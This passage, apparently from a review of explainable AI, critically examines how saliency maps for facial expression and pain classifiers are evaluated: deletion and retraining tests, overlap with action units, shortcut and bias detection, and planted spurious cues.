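The pixels that replace a covered region may also resemble something meaningful. Limmer's (2020) bachelor's thesis, *Implementation and Comparison of Occlusion-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, describes a network that plays Ms Pac-Man. Maps made by covering parts of the screen with grey squares never highlighted Pac-Man or the ghosts. The walls of the maze were also grey, so the network may have treated the squares as walls. When Limmer used black squares instead, the maps clearly highlighted Pac-Man.

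A black patch over the lips might look like a wide-open mouth and raise the score for surprise. A skin-coloured patch might look like a closed mouth, in which case the test changes the expression instead of removing it. Blurring avoids hard edges, but a blurred smile may still contain a pale strip where the teeth were.

One partial solution is to compare the map with a random one. *EvalAttAI* (2023) runs the same test with random noise in place of the map. If deleting random pixels lowers the accuracy as much as deleting the highlighted ones, the map is no better than noise at finding the pixels that affect accuracy. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) instead deletes pixels once from the most important and once from the least important. The replacements damage the image in both cases, so the gap between the two accuracy curves is better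 evidence about the map than either curve alone. However, the damage may not be equal, because a patch on the forehead could pass for a fringe, while a patch on the mouth could pass for little other than a mask or a hand.

*Poly-CAM* concludes from such problems that visual assessment remains the "golden standard" for comparing maps. But the randomisation tests showed that people can find a map convincing even when it hardly depends on the network, so looking at the maps can't make up for a flawed deletion test.

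### Pitfalls in a breast MRI study

The choice of replacement can strongly affect the result of a deletion test. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency maps on a transformer that classifies breast scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced a patch with a fixed value: black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The black and white values lay far outside the range of the real scans. The fourth, attention masking, left the patch out of the transformer's calculation, so it needed no replacement.

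The table shows the area under the deletion curve for a random order and for the two best methods. Lower values are better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights across layers and uses gradients to make them specific to a label.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
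| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Switching from black patches to attention masking hardly changes Grad-CAM's result, but it changes the random order's result a great deal. With black patches, deleting random parts of the scan lowered the model's confidence almost as fast as deleting the parts that Grad-CAM highlighted, and Grad-CAM beat the random order by only 0.008. The patches themselves probably caused most of the drop. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead was 0.176. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM column couldn't tell that the black-patch test was nearly worthless.

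Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changed depending on the replacement used, but the change at the top is small, since the confidence intervals of the two best methods overlap in every row. More importantly, black patches made it almost impossible to tell good maps from random ones. Attention masking avoids this problem but works only for transformers, so it would suit many newer expression classifiers but not the convolutional networks behind many of the published heatmaps.

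Their second warning is that attention maps are the same for every label, whereas a deletion test tracks the probability of one label and so favours methods that explain that label specifically. For a fairer comparison, the researchers averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes. Grad-CAM's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random order's 0.512, while a plain map of the last layer's attention scored 0.407. Grad-CAM therefore went from clearly better than attention to clearly worse. Fan and colleagues' comparison of expression classifiers had the same mismatch, because it used Grad-CAM for one network and attention for the others.

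The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the study covers one task and one network, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to faces. Low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, because a faithful map should match what the model computes even when the model is wrong. Poolpol and colleagues also cite evidence that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its saliency map.

### Retraining without the highlighted pixels

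Another way to deal with unfamiliar patches is to train a network on them. Hooker and colleagues proposed a benchmark that removes the pixels a map highlights most, trains a new network on the altered images and measures the drop in accuracy. If the map found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained on images with random pixels removed. According to Poolpol and colleagues' summary, several attribution methods did about as badly as a random ranking.

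The new network was trained on images with many grey patches, so the patches are no longer unusual inputs. But the test now measures what a different network can learn, not what the original one used. Suppose the original recognises smiles by the mouth, and the cheeks carry almost the same information. With every mouth removed, a new network can learn to use the cheeks and lose little accuracy. A map that highlighted the mouth would then get a poor score, even though it described the original network correctly.

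The patches can also reveal the emotion label. If the maps mark the mouth on happy faces and the brows on angry ones, the new network can learn that a missing mouth means "happy" and missing brows mean "angry". It may then stay accurate even when no expression is visible. Poolpol and colleagues report that later work found that fixed replacement values can distort results, which led to tests such as ROAD that keep the altered images closer to natural ones.

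Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing four methods at five levels of removal requires training 20 new networks, before any repeats to check for chance differences. Retraining is a reasonable way to compare methods on a large dataset, but it can't establish whether one map of the woman at the party is faithful.

### Tests on emotion classifiers

Ter Burg and Kaya (2022) ran one of the few numerical tests in the 29 papers that Johnson and colleagues reviewed. In *Comparing Approaches for Explaining DNN-Based Facial Expression Classifications*, they trained a network on up to 40 measurements of the face, such as the width of the mouth and the slope of the eyebrows. The network had separate versions for frontal and half-turned faces and reached about 79% accuracy. They explained its predictions with SHAP and analysed the fidelity of the explanations, which usually means how closely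 an explanation reproduces the model's output. They report that the explanations approximate the network well, based on their fidelity and accuracy scores.

This is encouraging for SHAP on facial measurements, but some of the agreement may be automatic, because SHAP values add up to the model's output by design. The result also doesn't show whether heatmaps are faithful. Ter Burg and Kaya made Grad-CAM heatmaps for a second, convolutional network, but used them as the comparison in a user study.

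Deletion tests are easier with facial measurements than with images. A researcher can replace the mouth's width with its average value without covering part of the face with a patch. But the altered measurements may still describe an impossible face, such as one with a narrow mouth whose corners are as far apart as in a broad smile.

Limmer's thesis tested heatmaps on a network trained to recognise eight expressions from AffectNet. It compared four methods on four faces, using an insertion test that starts from a blurred photograph. RISE did best, as the probability of the predicted label rose quickly for all four faces. Covering the face with squares worked well for three. LIME and a method that blurs parts of the face did worse. Limmer left out the deletion test because it hides parts of the image, much as the four methods do to make their maps.

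Four faces are too few to rank the methods, and the test put LIME at a disadvantage. LIME had selected only a few patches, so after restoring those, Limmer had to restore the remaining pixels in random order. On the fourth face, a correctly recognised smile, the map made with squares highlighted one side of the face next to the nose, whereas the other three maps highlighted one or both corners of the mouth. The map made with squares still did well in the insertion test, perhaps because either region was enough for the network to recognise the smile. If so, a good insertion score doesn't mean that a map has found everything the network uses. Limmer also ran the randomisation test, but only on the Pac-Man network.

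In *Model-driven validation of visual explanations for multimodal emotion recognition*, Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues (2025) compared explanation methods on networks that recognise emotions from physiological signals. Using an automated selection procedure, they found Integrated Gradients the most reliable at capturing global explanations. Brain and body signals have no facial regions to mask, so the result can't simply be applied to photographs.

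Researchers in face recognition, where the task is to identify a person, have adapted deletion and insertion more systematically. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) measures the share of pixels that must be removed before the similarity between two faces falls to a set threshold. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) measures how the system's overall recognition performance changes as pixels are removed. An FER version could delete the most highlighted 10% of every test face and compare the accuracy for each expression with the accuracy after deleting a random 10%. Khaireddin and Chen could have used such a comparison to find out whether their network relied on the backgrounds that appear bright in their maps or the mapping method highlighted them in error.

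## Judging maps by their agreement with human knowledge of faces

FER researchers can check saliency maps in a way that researchers in most other fields can't. The Facial Action Coding System describes the movements that make up an expression, so they can see whether a map highlights the places where those movements happen. A map of the party photograph would pass if it highlighted the woman's lip corners and cheeks, but not if it highlighted her forehead. In many of the papers that Johnson and colleagues reviewed, researchers judged their explanations only by eye, so some version of this check is probably the most common one in the field.

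Lorch, Gebele and Brune (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, use agreement with human knowledge of faces to help choose between two methods, SHAP and LIME. On two collections of labelled faces, FER2013 and RAF-DB, they found SHAP's maps more consistent and reliable. These maps emphasised the mouth, eyes and cheeks, which match the action units, and they count this match as a gain in interpretability. They add that the maps are not sufficient alone and that an expert has to interpret them.

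SHAP may well be the better method, but its agreement with human knowledge of faces is weak evidence for that. Each of the six basic emotions involves at least one action unit around the mouth, eyes or cheeks, so a map that highlighted all three areas on every face would partly match for any label. Consistency doesn't show that SHAP is better either, because an edge detector also gives exactly the same picture every time it runs on the same image.

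Agreement with human knowledge is an even weaker test when many regions count as acceptable. *Using deep learning models to decode emotional states in horses* compares LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on two correctly labelled pictures of comfortable horses. LIME highlighted the mouth and nostrils in both. SHAP highlighted the front of the nose and the ears in one picture and the neck in the other. Grad-CAM highlighted the neck in the first, and the nose and part of the background in the second. The paper describes these areas as generally consistent with the expected features. If all three methods can pass this test while disagreeing about the same prediction, passing is weak evidence that any of them is accurate.

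### Measuring the overlap

Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, used a measurement instead of a visual check. They trained twelve convolutional networks to recognise six expressions, using five collections of mostly posed faces, including JAFFE. Nine networks were general image classifiers and three came from earlier research on expression recognition. Eight of the general classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the other four networks started from scratch. The researchers trained each network five times and tested it on different people each time. Eleven networks were 80% to 84% accurate, and the twelfth, ResNet50, was 74% accurate.

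For each trained network and each expression, the researchers randomly chose 100 pictures that the network had labeled with that expression. They used LIME to explain each label, dividing the picture into about 30 patches and making 1,000 partly blackened copies. They then warped the resulting maps onto a standard face and averaged them, which gave one heatmap per network and expression, or 72 in all. An automatic threshold marked every pixel in each heatmap as either important or unimportant.

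The researchers based the regions for comparison on the action units that Friesen and Ekman associate with each expression. They found the landmarks or triangles on the standard face that match these units, marked the area around them and merged related areas. They call the results Ekman masks and treat them as the regions that people use, although no human observers took part in setting them.

The main measure is intersection over union (IoU). For a heatmap region H and a mask M, it is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

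IoU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

Intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. Suppose the mask covers 100 squares of a grid, the heatmap covers 90, and they share 38. Together they cover 152 squares, so the IoU is 38/152 = 0.25. Precision, the share of the heatmap that lies inside the mask, is 38/90, or about 0.42. Recall, the share of the mask that the heatmap covers, is 38/100 = 0.38.

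These invented numbers are close to the real averages. The mean IoU was 0.25, with networks ranging from 0.21 for AlexNet to 0.31 for InceptionV3. (An earlier version of the paper reported a mean of 0.27 and a range of 0.21 to 0.33.) The table shows the averages over all twelve networks.

| Expression | Action units in the mask | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
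| Disgust | 9, 15 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Fear | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 20, 26 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Happiness | 6, 12 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that the networks and people rely on substantially different parts of the face. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that the heatmaps don't follow Friesen and Ekman's list. People may not follow it either. Testing this would require recording where observers look, or asking them to click on the parts they used.

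It is also hard to judge how low 0.25 is without knowing the size of the masks. A region placed at random has an expected precision equal to the share of the picture that the mask covers. If the masks covered 40% of the picture, the average precision of 0.41 would be about what chance would give, but if they covered 15%, it would be far better than chance.

The averaged heatmap for happiness is brightest at the mouth, which the researchers describe as human-like, yet the IoU for happiness is the second lowest of the six emotions. The mask includes the cheek raiser as well as the lip corner puller, and even the best networks missed the lines around the nose.

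The researchers also infer that the networks use smaller regions than people do, because precision was higher than recall. Dividing recall by precision gives the heatmap's area relative to the mask's. Using the average scores, this ratio is 0.38/0.41, so the heatmaps were only about 7% smaller than the masks. The threshold also affects the heatmaps' size, so such a small difference is weak evidence about the networks.

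Networks with more overlap were not more accurate. ResNet50, the least accurate network, had the second-highest overlap (IoU 0.28). The other eleven were almost equally accurate, although their overlap varied by half. Twelve networks are too few to rule out a relationship, but overlap would not have helped anyone pick the best classifier among them.

Architecture and training history seemed to matter more. For most expressions, the eight networks pretrained on ImageNet produced heatmaps that resembled one another, and the maps from VGG16 and VGG19, which share a design, were very similar. The four networks trained from scratch were also much shallower, so the study can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of depth.

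### How the outline affects the score

An emotion involves several movements, which makes its expected region debatable. Finzel, Rieger and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Specific Evaluation of Visual Explanations for Application-Grounded Facial Expression Recognition*, studied networks that detect single action units, where the expected place is much clearer. They computed LRP maps and measured what share of the positive relevance fell inside the right region:

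μ = R_in / R_tot

They used only pictures in which the network had correctly detected the action unit. Even so, the average share for the VGG-16 network ranged from 0.8% for action unit 17 (the chin raiser) to 23.9% for action unit 10 (the upper lip raiser).

The share of relevance in the expected region was only weakly related to how well the network detected each movement. For action unit 25 (parted lips), the network had one of the best F1-scores on the test recordings, 0.69, but the share was only 3.6%. Action unit 10 had the highest share, but its F1-score was 0.19. Across all 13 action units, the correlation between the two measures was about −0.1.

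The score can depend heavily on how a facial region is outlined. Finzel and colleagues scored the same maps from a second network twice, once with rectangular boxes and once with tighter polygons drawn from facial landmarks. For action unit 4, the brow lowerer, 58% of the relevance on one dataset fell inside the box but only 12% inside the polygon. Finzel and colleagues prefer polygons because boxes can include other parts of the face and even the background. They also acknowledge that they did not adjust for the size of the regions, so high scores are harder to reach for small regions.

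A map that looks right can also have a low share of its relevance in the expected region. Suppose that region takes up 5% of the pixels, each with a relevance of 5, and every other pixel has a relevance of 1. The region would stand out clearly, but it would hold only 25 of every 120 units of relevance, or 21%. Finzel and colleagues suggest that many pixels with low values could explain some of their results.

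### Maps of animal faces

Research on animals uses the same check, though scientists know less about animals' expressions. *A segment-based framework for explainability in animal affective computing* (2025) divides the face into meaningful parts and scores how well a saliency map aligns with them. In tests on three datasets, covering pain in cats and horses and emotions in dogs, the eye area was the most important to the classifiers. The paper proposes that the score can indicate a classifier's quality where biologists already know which parts matter, and can help to assess whether a classifier uses meaningful regions where researchers are still looking for new signs of pain or emotion.

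It is hard to judge saliency maps by whether they match known facial signs of emotion and also use them to find new signs. A map that reveals a new sign will look bad because it doesn't match the known ones. If researchers accept the new sign, they need some other reason to trust the map.

Other studies have singled out different parts. Tech4Animals, a research group at the University of Haifa, reports on a study of pain in cats in which the mouth was most important for classification and the ears least. In The Jerusalem Post's *Can a horse talk and tell you when it’s in pain?*, a researcher says his team "proved" that its model for horses focuses on anatomically relevant regions, especially the ears and cheek muscles. The eyes, mouth, ears and cheeks are all plausible places to look for pain, so we can't use plausibility to determine which maps are faithful. The findings may differ because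 the animals, networks and explanation methods differed.

A good classifier should probably depart from the experts' list sometimes. *Explainable automated recognition of emotional states from canine facial expressions* used videos of 29 Labradors in situations meant to produce either positive anticipation or frustration. One system detected facial movements from a coding system for dogs, then classified them with a decision tree. It was right over 71% of the time, while a neural network that didn't use the coding system was right over 89% of the time. Some of the gap may come from errors in detecting the movements. But the network may also use real signs of emotion that the coding system leaves out, and a faithful map would then disagree with the experts.

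### Training networks to match action-unit maps

Researchers can train a system to produce maps that agree with human knowledge of faces. In *Guided Interpretable Facial Expression Recognition via Spatial Action Unit Cues*, Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2024) build a target map for each training picture. They look up the action units listed for the picture's emotion label, then use facial landmarks to mark where those units lie on the face. The map includes every listed unit, whether or not the person in the picture is making that movement.

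The network's own map, T, is the plain average of the feature maps in one layer. The researchers compare it with the target by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they have no bright areas in common:

R(T, A) = Σ TᵢAᵢ / (‖T‖ × ‖A‖)

Training then minimises

L = −log p + λ(1 − R(T, A))

where p is the probability of the correct label and λ sets how much the match counts. In their experiments on RAF-DB with one of the networks, accuracy improved until λ was about 4 and declined at large values.

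The method changed the maps far more than the predictions. A transformer called APViT had an accuracy of 91.00% on RAF-DB without the extra term and 91.03% with it, while the similarity of its maps to the target maps rose from 0.38 to 0.85. On AffectNet, its accuracy rose from 60.6% to 62.3%, and all the other networks tested improved by about 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

Belharbi and colleagues conclude that the network came to rely on different features that served both goals. That could be right, and the gains on AffectNet suggest that the target maps contain useful information. But averaging feature maps doesn't show which of them affect the score. For example, a layer could have two feature maps. The first has a value of 1 on the forehead, and the class score depends only on this map. The second has a value of 9 on the mouth, but later layers don't use it. The average is brightest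 on the mouth, although the mouth has no influence on the label. Training could therefore improve the match partly by filling unused feature maps with the expected pattern.

The Grad-CAM results make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its effect on the class score. For the network tested with it on RAF-DB, the Grad-CAM map's similarity to the target rose from 0.55 to 0.74 after the extra training. The similarity of the plain average of the same network's feature maps rose more, from 0.63 to 0.85. Testing the network with the expected regions deleted, both before and after the extra training, would show more directly whether it had come to depend on them.

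A bigger problem is that the map can look right when the network is wrong. The target map depends on the label, so the network learns to produce the typical "happy" pattern for faces it classifies as happy. If it mistakes a grimace for a smile, its map may well highlight the cheeks and lip corners as neatly as it would for a real smile. Without this training, the map might have looked strange. After such training, a good match mainly shows that the training worked, so it is no longer independent evidence about the network.

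### When agreement counts as evidence

When a network relies on the wrong features, a faithful map should disagree with human knowledge of faces. If the network relies on the background, for example, the background should be bright, as it was for one pain classifier. An unfaithful map may look right whatever the network does, so a match with the action units means either that the network uses the expression or that the method produces face-like pictures for any network.

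How much a match should change one's mind depends on the method, as some invented numbers show. Suppose half of all expression classifiers rely on the expression and half on some shortcut. With a faithful method, 90% of the first group and 20% of the second get maps that match the action units. The probability that a classifier with a matching map relies on the expression is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

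With a method that gives 90% of both groups a matching map, the probability stays at 0.5. Someone who thinks the two methods equally likely, and doesn't know which one produced the map, should settle on

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.55) = 0.62

because a shortcut classifier would then get a matching map 55% of the time. This is the best defence of the check. Once a randomisation test and a well-designed deletion test have shown that a map depends on the network and marks pixels that affect the score, its agreement with action units is real evidence that the network uses the expression. Such a network is also more likely to keep working when the backgrounds change. Without those tests, most of the value disappears.

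It is safer to treat agreement as a source of hypotheses, as Prajod, Schiller and colleagues (2021) did in *Do Deep Neural Networks Forget Facial Action Units?* They trained a network on eight emotion labels from AffectNet, then trained it to recognize pain using 1,000 pictures of 21 people with shoulder pain. In this second stage, they changed either only the output layers or also some or all of the convolutional layers. Changing all the layers raised the share of painful faces the network found from 54% to 71%.

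To see whether this had made the network worse at recognising emotions, they kept the convolutional layers fixed and retrained the output layers on emotions. The fully changed network recognised fewer faces showing surprise and contempt than the network whose convolutional layers had stayed the same. LRP maps of the two networks often looked identical, so the researchers subtracted one from the other and stretched the differences to fill the colour range. The network with the original convolutional layers seemed to put more weight on dimples (action unit 14) for contempt and on raised upper eyelids (action unit 5) for surprise. Both units belong to the emotions the fully changed network had become worse at recognising, and neither is typical of pain.

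After finding this match, Prajod and colleagues tested whether the two networks still contained information about these movements. They fed pictures from another dataset into each network, took the values from its last convolutional block and trained a simple linear classifier to detect the action unit from them. For the raised-eyelid test, they cropped out the mouth because raised eyelids often occur together with an open mouth. They repeated the procedure 500 times with different random splits.

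| Action unit | Mean F1-score, layers unchanged | Mean F1-score, all layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 14, dimpler | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| 5, upper lid raiser | 84.4% | 83.9% |

Both differences were in the predicted direction and statistically significant, but small. The 500 repetitions reused the same pictures, so they are not independent, and the very low p-values overstate the certainty. Nearly all the information about raised eyelids remained, so its loss is unlikely to explain most of the drop in surprise. The network may still contain the information without using it, which this test can't detect. Testing a movement typical of pain, such as the brow lowerer, would show whether the loss was specific to the two units or affected the face in general.

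### From expression to emotion

Even if a map is faithful and matches the action units perfectly, it only connects a label to an expression. The rules that connect expressions to emotions come from psychology, and psychologists disagree about them. Manno and colleagues (2025) outline the main positions. Basic emotion theories link a few emotions, such as fear and happiness, to particular facial movements that evolution may have shaped. Dimensional theories describe emotions by a few continuous qualities, such as pleasantness and intensity, and treat fear or happiness as combinations of these.

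*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the way people express an emotion varies a great deal across cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. Similar facial movements can also accompany different emotions, and a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion.

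Their review separates two questions that are easy to confuse. Reliability is how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, and specificity is how rarely others make it. Suppose people smile in 80% of their happy moments and 30% of their other moments, and are happy 40% of the time. The probability that a smiling person is happy is then

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.64

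With these invented figures, a perfect smile detector would be wrong about happiness for more than a third of the smiles it found, even though its heatmaps would correctly highlight the smile every time.

Defenders of basic emotion theory responded partly by broadening it. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), which appeared alongside the review, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argue that people express dozens of distinct emotions through the face, body and voice, so testing six emotions and six standard faces cannot show what facial expressions reveal in general. This is a reasonable defence of expressions as a source of information, but it gives little support to classifiers with only six or seven labels, or to masks that assign each label a fixed set of movements.

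Suppose a man scowls because he is concentrating. A classifier labels him "angry", and the saliency map highlights his lowered brow. Deleting the brow from the image lowers the anger score, and action unit 4, the lowering of the brow, is on the list of action units for anger. The map passes both checks even though the man isn't angry. Comparing the map with the action units can't reveal this mistake, because the mistake comes from the rule that links a scowl to anger.

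Observers rely on the situation as well as the face. In *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025), Han and Gratch used 100 seven-second videos of people learning the result of a round in a game. Both players had chosen whether to share a pot of lottery tickets or try to steal it. Some annotators saw only the face, some read only a description of the game and the result, and some had both. Each video received 20 ratings per condition.

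Han and Gratch start from a theory in which observers judge the face and the situation separately and then multiply the probabilities:

P(e | c, f) ∝ P(e | f) × P(e | c) / P(e)

Here e is the emotion, f the face and c the situation. Suppose a player is smiling after their partner has stolen the pot, and that joy and anger are the only options and equally common. The probability of joy is 0.8 given the face alone and 0.1 given the situation alone. Multiplying the two probabilities for each emotion gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for joy and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for anger, so the combined probability of joy is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31.

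The theory gives the face and the situation equal weight when they are equally certain, but the annotators did not always do so. For the most expressive third of the videos, 82% of the judgements made with full information were closer to the judgements from the face alone than to those from the situation alone. For the least expressive third, the face and the situation had about equal influence. Han and Gratch therefore weight the face by an exponent w, which rises with its expressiveness, and the situation by an exponent 1 − w. With w = 0.9, the smiling player's probability of joy rises from 0.31 to 0.74.

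Automatic systems also usually agreed more closely with the annotators when they had information about the situation. EmoNet, which estimates how pleasant an emotion is from the face, had a correlation of 0.43 with the ratings made with full information. Combining its estimate with a language model's estimate from the written description raised the correlation to 0.53. The study covers one game in which people smiled a lot, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. The ratings record what observers perceived, and Han and Gratch leave it to future work to compare them with what the players said they felt.

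## Using maps to find background cues and group bias

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the expression, such as the background. Accuracy figures often don't reveal shortcuts, because the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures, so the shortcut works on both. A saliency map can reveal one in a single picture. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. This ability to reveal shortcuts is the best argument for saliency maps. It fits Müller's review of 68 user studies, which found that maps mostly helped people judge an AI system when its prediction was wrong.

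Maps can also raise suspicions about how a network uses facial features. *Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions* (Deuschel, Finzel and Rieger, 2020) reproduces an LRP map for a network that estimates age. The map suggests that the network had learned to treat a smile as evidence against old age.

### A pain classifier that used more than the face

In *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions*, Weitz, Hassan and colleagues (2019) wanted to help nursing staff notice pain in patients who cannot speak. They retrained VGG-Face, an existing face network, to distinguish pain, happiness and disgust, using about 24,000 video frames of each from the BioVid collection. In the pain videos, a device heated the volunteers' right arms. The happy and disgusted frames came from a separate part of the collection, which the paper describes as posed. In the best of five test rounds, the network was 67% accurate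 and mistook 28% of the happy faces for pain.

Weitz and colleagues then compared LRP and LIME on two test frames of one person in pain. The LRP maps showed that the eyes, nose and mouth contributed to both pain and happiness. LIME, set to display the five most important patches, marked areas outside the face in both frames. In one frame, it marked part of the neck as supporting the label.

They repeated the comparison on six pictures from two other collections. In the four happy or disgusted faces, LIME marked the expected features, and the background did not support the label. In one of the two pain pictures, parts of the face counted as evidence against pain, while a patch of hair counted as evidence for it. The network mislabelled the other pain picture as disgust, and hair was again among the relevant areas.

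The evidence is eight pictures. Regions outside the face are highlighted in all four pain pictures and in none of the other four. A learned shortcut could explain this, because the two parts of BioVid may have differed in posture, framing or lighting. But such a difference would not easily explain the highlighted hair in pictures from another collection. LIME also displays five patches even when the fifth hardly matters.

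Weitz and colleagues conclude that the network pays attention to areas outside the face and that this partly explains its low accuracy. They could have tested this by blanking out everything except the face in all 14,322 test frames and measuring the accuracy again. Citing the study, Manresa-Yee and colleagues say that the network also looked at the background, but the areas Weitz and colleagues name are the neck and hair.

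Instead of this kind of inspection, Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*, used thousands of pictures to measure the share of positive LRP relevance that fell inside the expected region, as Finzel and colleagues did. Their network detected eight action units related to pain. On their largest collection, the average share ranged from 20% for the upper lip raiser to 50% for the brow lowerer. In some pictures, the network correctly detected a lowered brow while the map highlighted the white background near the bottom of the image.

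The same network beat OpenFace, an established program, on all seven action units that Rieger and colleagues compared. They suspect that the training data were biased or that the network had overfitted, but they tested neither explanation. Their measure also did not show where the network would fail. When the network was tested on videos of people with real shoulder pain instead of actors, its F1-score for the nose wrinkler fell from 0.48 to 0.09, yet the share of relevance in the expected region rose from 36% to 69%. The comparison is imperfect because the share covers only correct detections.

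### Women's and men's faces

Manresa-Yee and colleagues used heatmaps to study how gender affects what a network learns. They judged the gender of the people in the AffectNet pictures by eye, then trained the same type of network on pictures of women, of men and of both.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 52.0% | 42.9% | 47.6% |
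| Men only | 46.5% | 47.8% | 47.1% |
| Women and men | 54.8% | 52.7% | 53.8% |

The accuracy figures already show that a network trained only on women did nine points worse on men. Mixed training gave the best results, but the mixed set apparently combined the other two, so it would have had about twice as many pictures, which could explain some of the gain. Deuschel and colleagues avoided this problem in a similar experiment on action units by using 37 people in every training set, but they still could not conclude that skewed data alone caused the lower performance they found.

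A breakdown of the errors by gender and emotion is more informative than a heatmap and can be made without one. The network trained on women recognised 70% of the happy women but only 40% of the happy men, and labelled a quarter of the happy men as disgusted. The network trained on men recognised 41% of the angry men and 25% of the angry women.

Manresa-Yee and colleagues compared averaged LIME maps from a network trained and tested on images of women with those from one trained and tested on images of men. The maps differed most for disgust, happiness and surprise. For disgust, the women's map highlighted the mouth and chin, while the men's map highlighted the area between the mouth and the eyes. For happiness, both highlighted the lower face, but the men's map also included the cheeks.

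These differences only partly match the errors. The maps for disgust differed strongly, yet the two networks' accuracy on disgust fell by only about 5 and 1.5 percentage points when they were tested on the other gender. The maps for anger were more alike, yet the accuracy of the network trained on men fell by 16 points on angry women. Manresa-Yee and colleagues themselves warn that similar heatmaps can hide differences in features, such as whether a frown is present.

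Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since networks trained on the same data can produce quite different maps. Training two networks on random halves of the women's pictures would show how much maps differ by chance.

Biased labels may also cause a gender difference. If annotators are quicker to call a smile "happy" on a woman than on a man, the network will learn to do the same, and its maps may highlight the mouth for both. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, look for this bias by comparing emotion labels with action units measured by software. They first checked that the software worked equally well for both genders. It detected the lip corner puller with an accuracy of 88.7% for men and 88.5% for women. Chen and Joo found that labels were biased, especially for happy and angry faces, and Manresa-Yee and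 colleagues cite this as a limitation of their own study. If biased labels are the cause, adding more pictures labelled the same way will not help.

### Older faces

In their 2025 study of age bias, Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained three types of network on about 257,000 AffectNet pictures and used software to estimate each person's age. The most accurate type had an average F1-score of 0.78 on children, 0.84 on adults under 60 and 0.75 on older people. All three often labelled older people's neutral faces as sad or angry, and children's sad and angry faces as neutral.

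The averaged gradient maps changed little with age. For sadness, anger and neutral faces, they highlighted the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the lips. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and folds in these areas confuse the networks. This is plausible, but the maps can't explain the errors by themselves, because similar maps accompanied opposite errors in children and older people. All the older faces also came from one collection, FACES, whose lighting or posing style may have contributed to the errors. FACES includes younger adults too, so comparing the age groups within it would help to separate the effects of age from those of the collection.

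The most successful remedy was to give each training picture a weight of

w = N_min / N

where N is the number of pictures with the same expression and age group, and N_min is the number in the rarest such combination. If the rarest combination has 100 pictures and another has 10,000, each picture in the larger group gets a weight of 0.01. This raised the best network's F1-score on older people from 0.753 to 0.814, at the cost of about 0.01 on children. The method requires age estimates and a count of the pictures, but no heatmaps.

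Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that a change in the regions the network used was key to the improvement. Their results make this doubtful, because the largest gain was on neutral faces, whose maps changed little.

### Planting a shortcut

Nobody knew for certain what the networks in these studies relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut in the training images and checking whether the maps reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, and trained other models on unaltered images for comparison.

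They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted cue, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. When hand X-rays contained the tag, the maps of models that relied on it scored 0.65 to 0.81. For the blurred background, they scored only 0.13 to 0.21. The maps of clean models often highlighted the tag too, as the results for dogs show.

| Method | Similarity to ideal map, model relies on tag | Similarity to ideal map, clean model |
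|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily suspect a clean model of relying on it. However, the small differences in the table mean little because the similarity score is a poor measure. In a test with simple shapes, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) found in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map.

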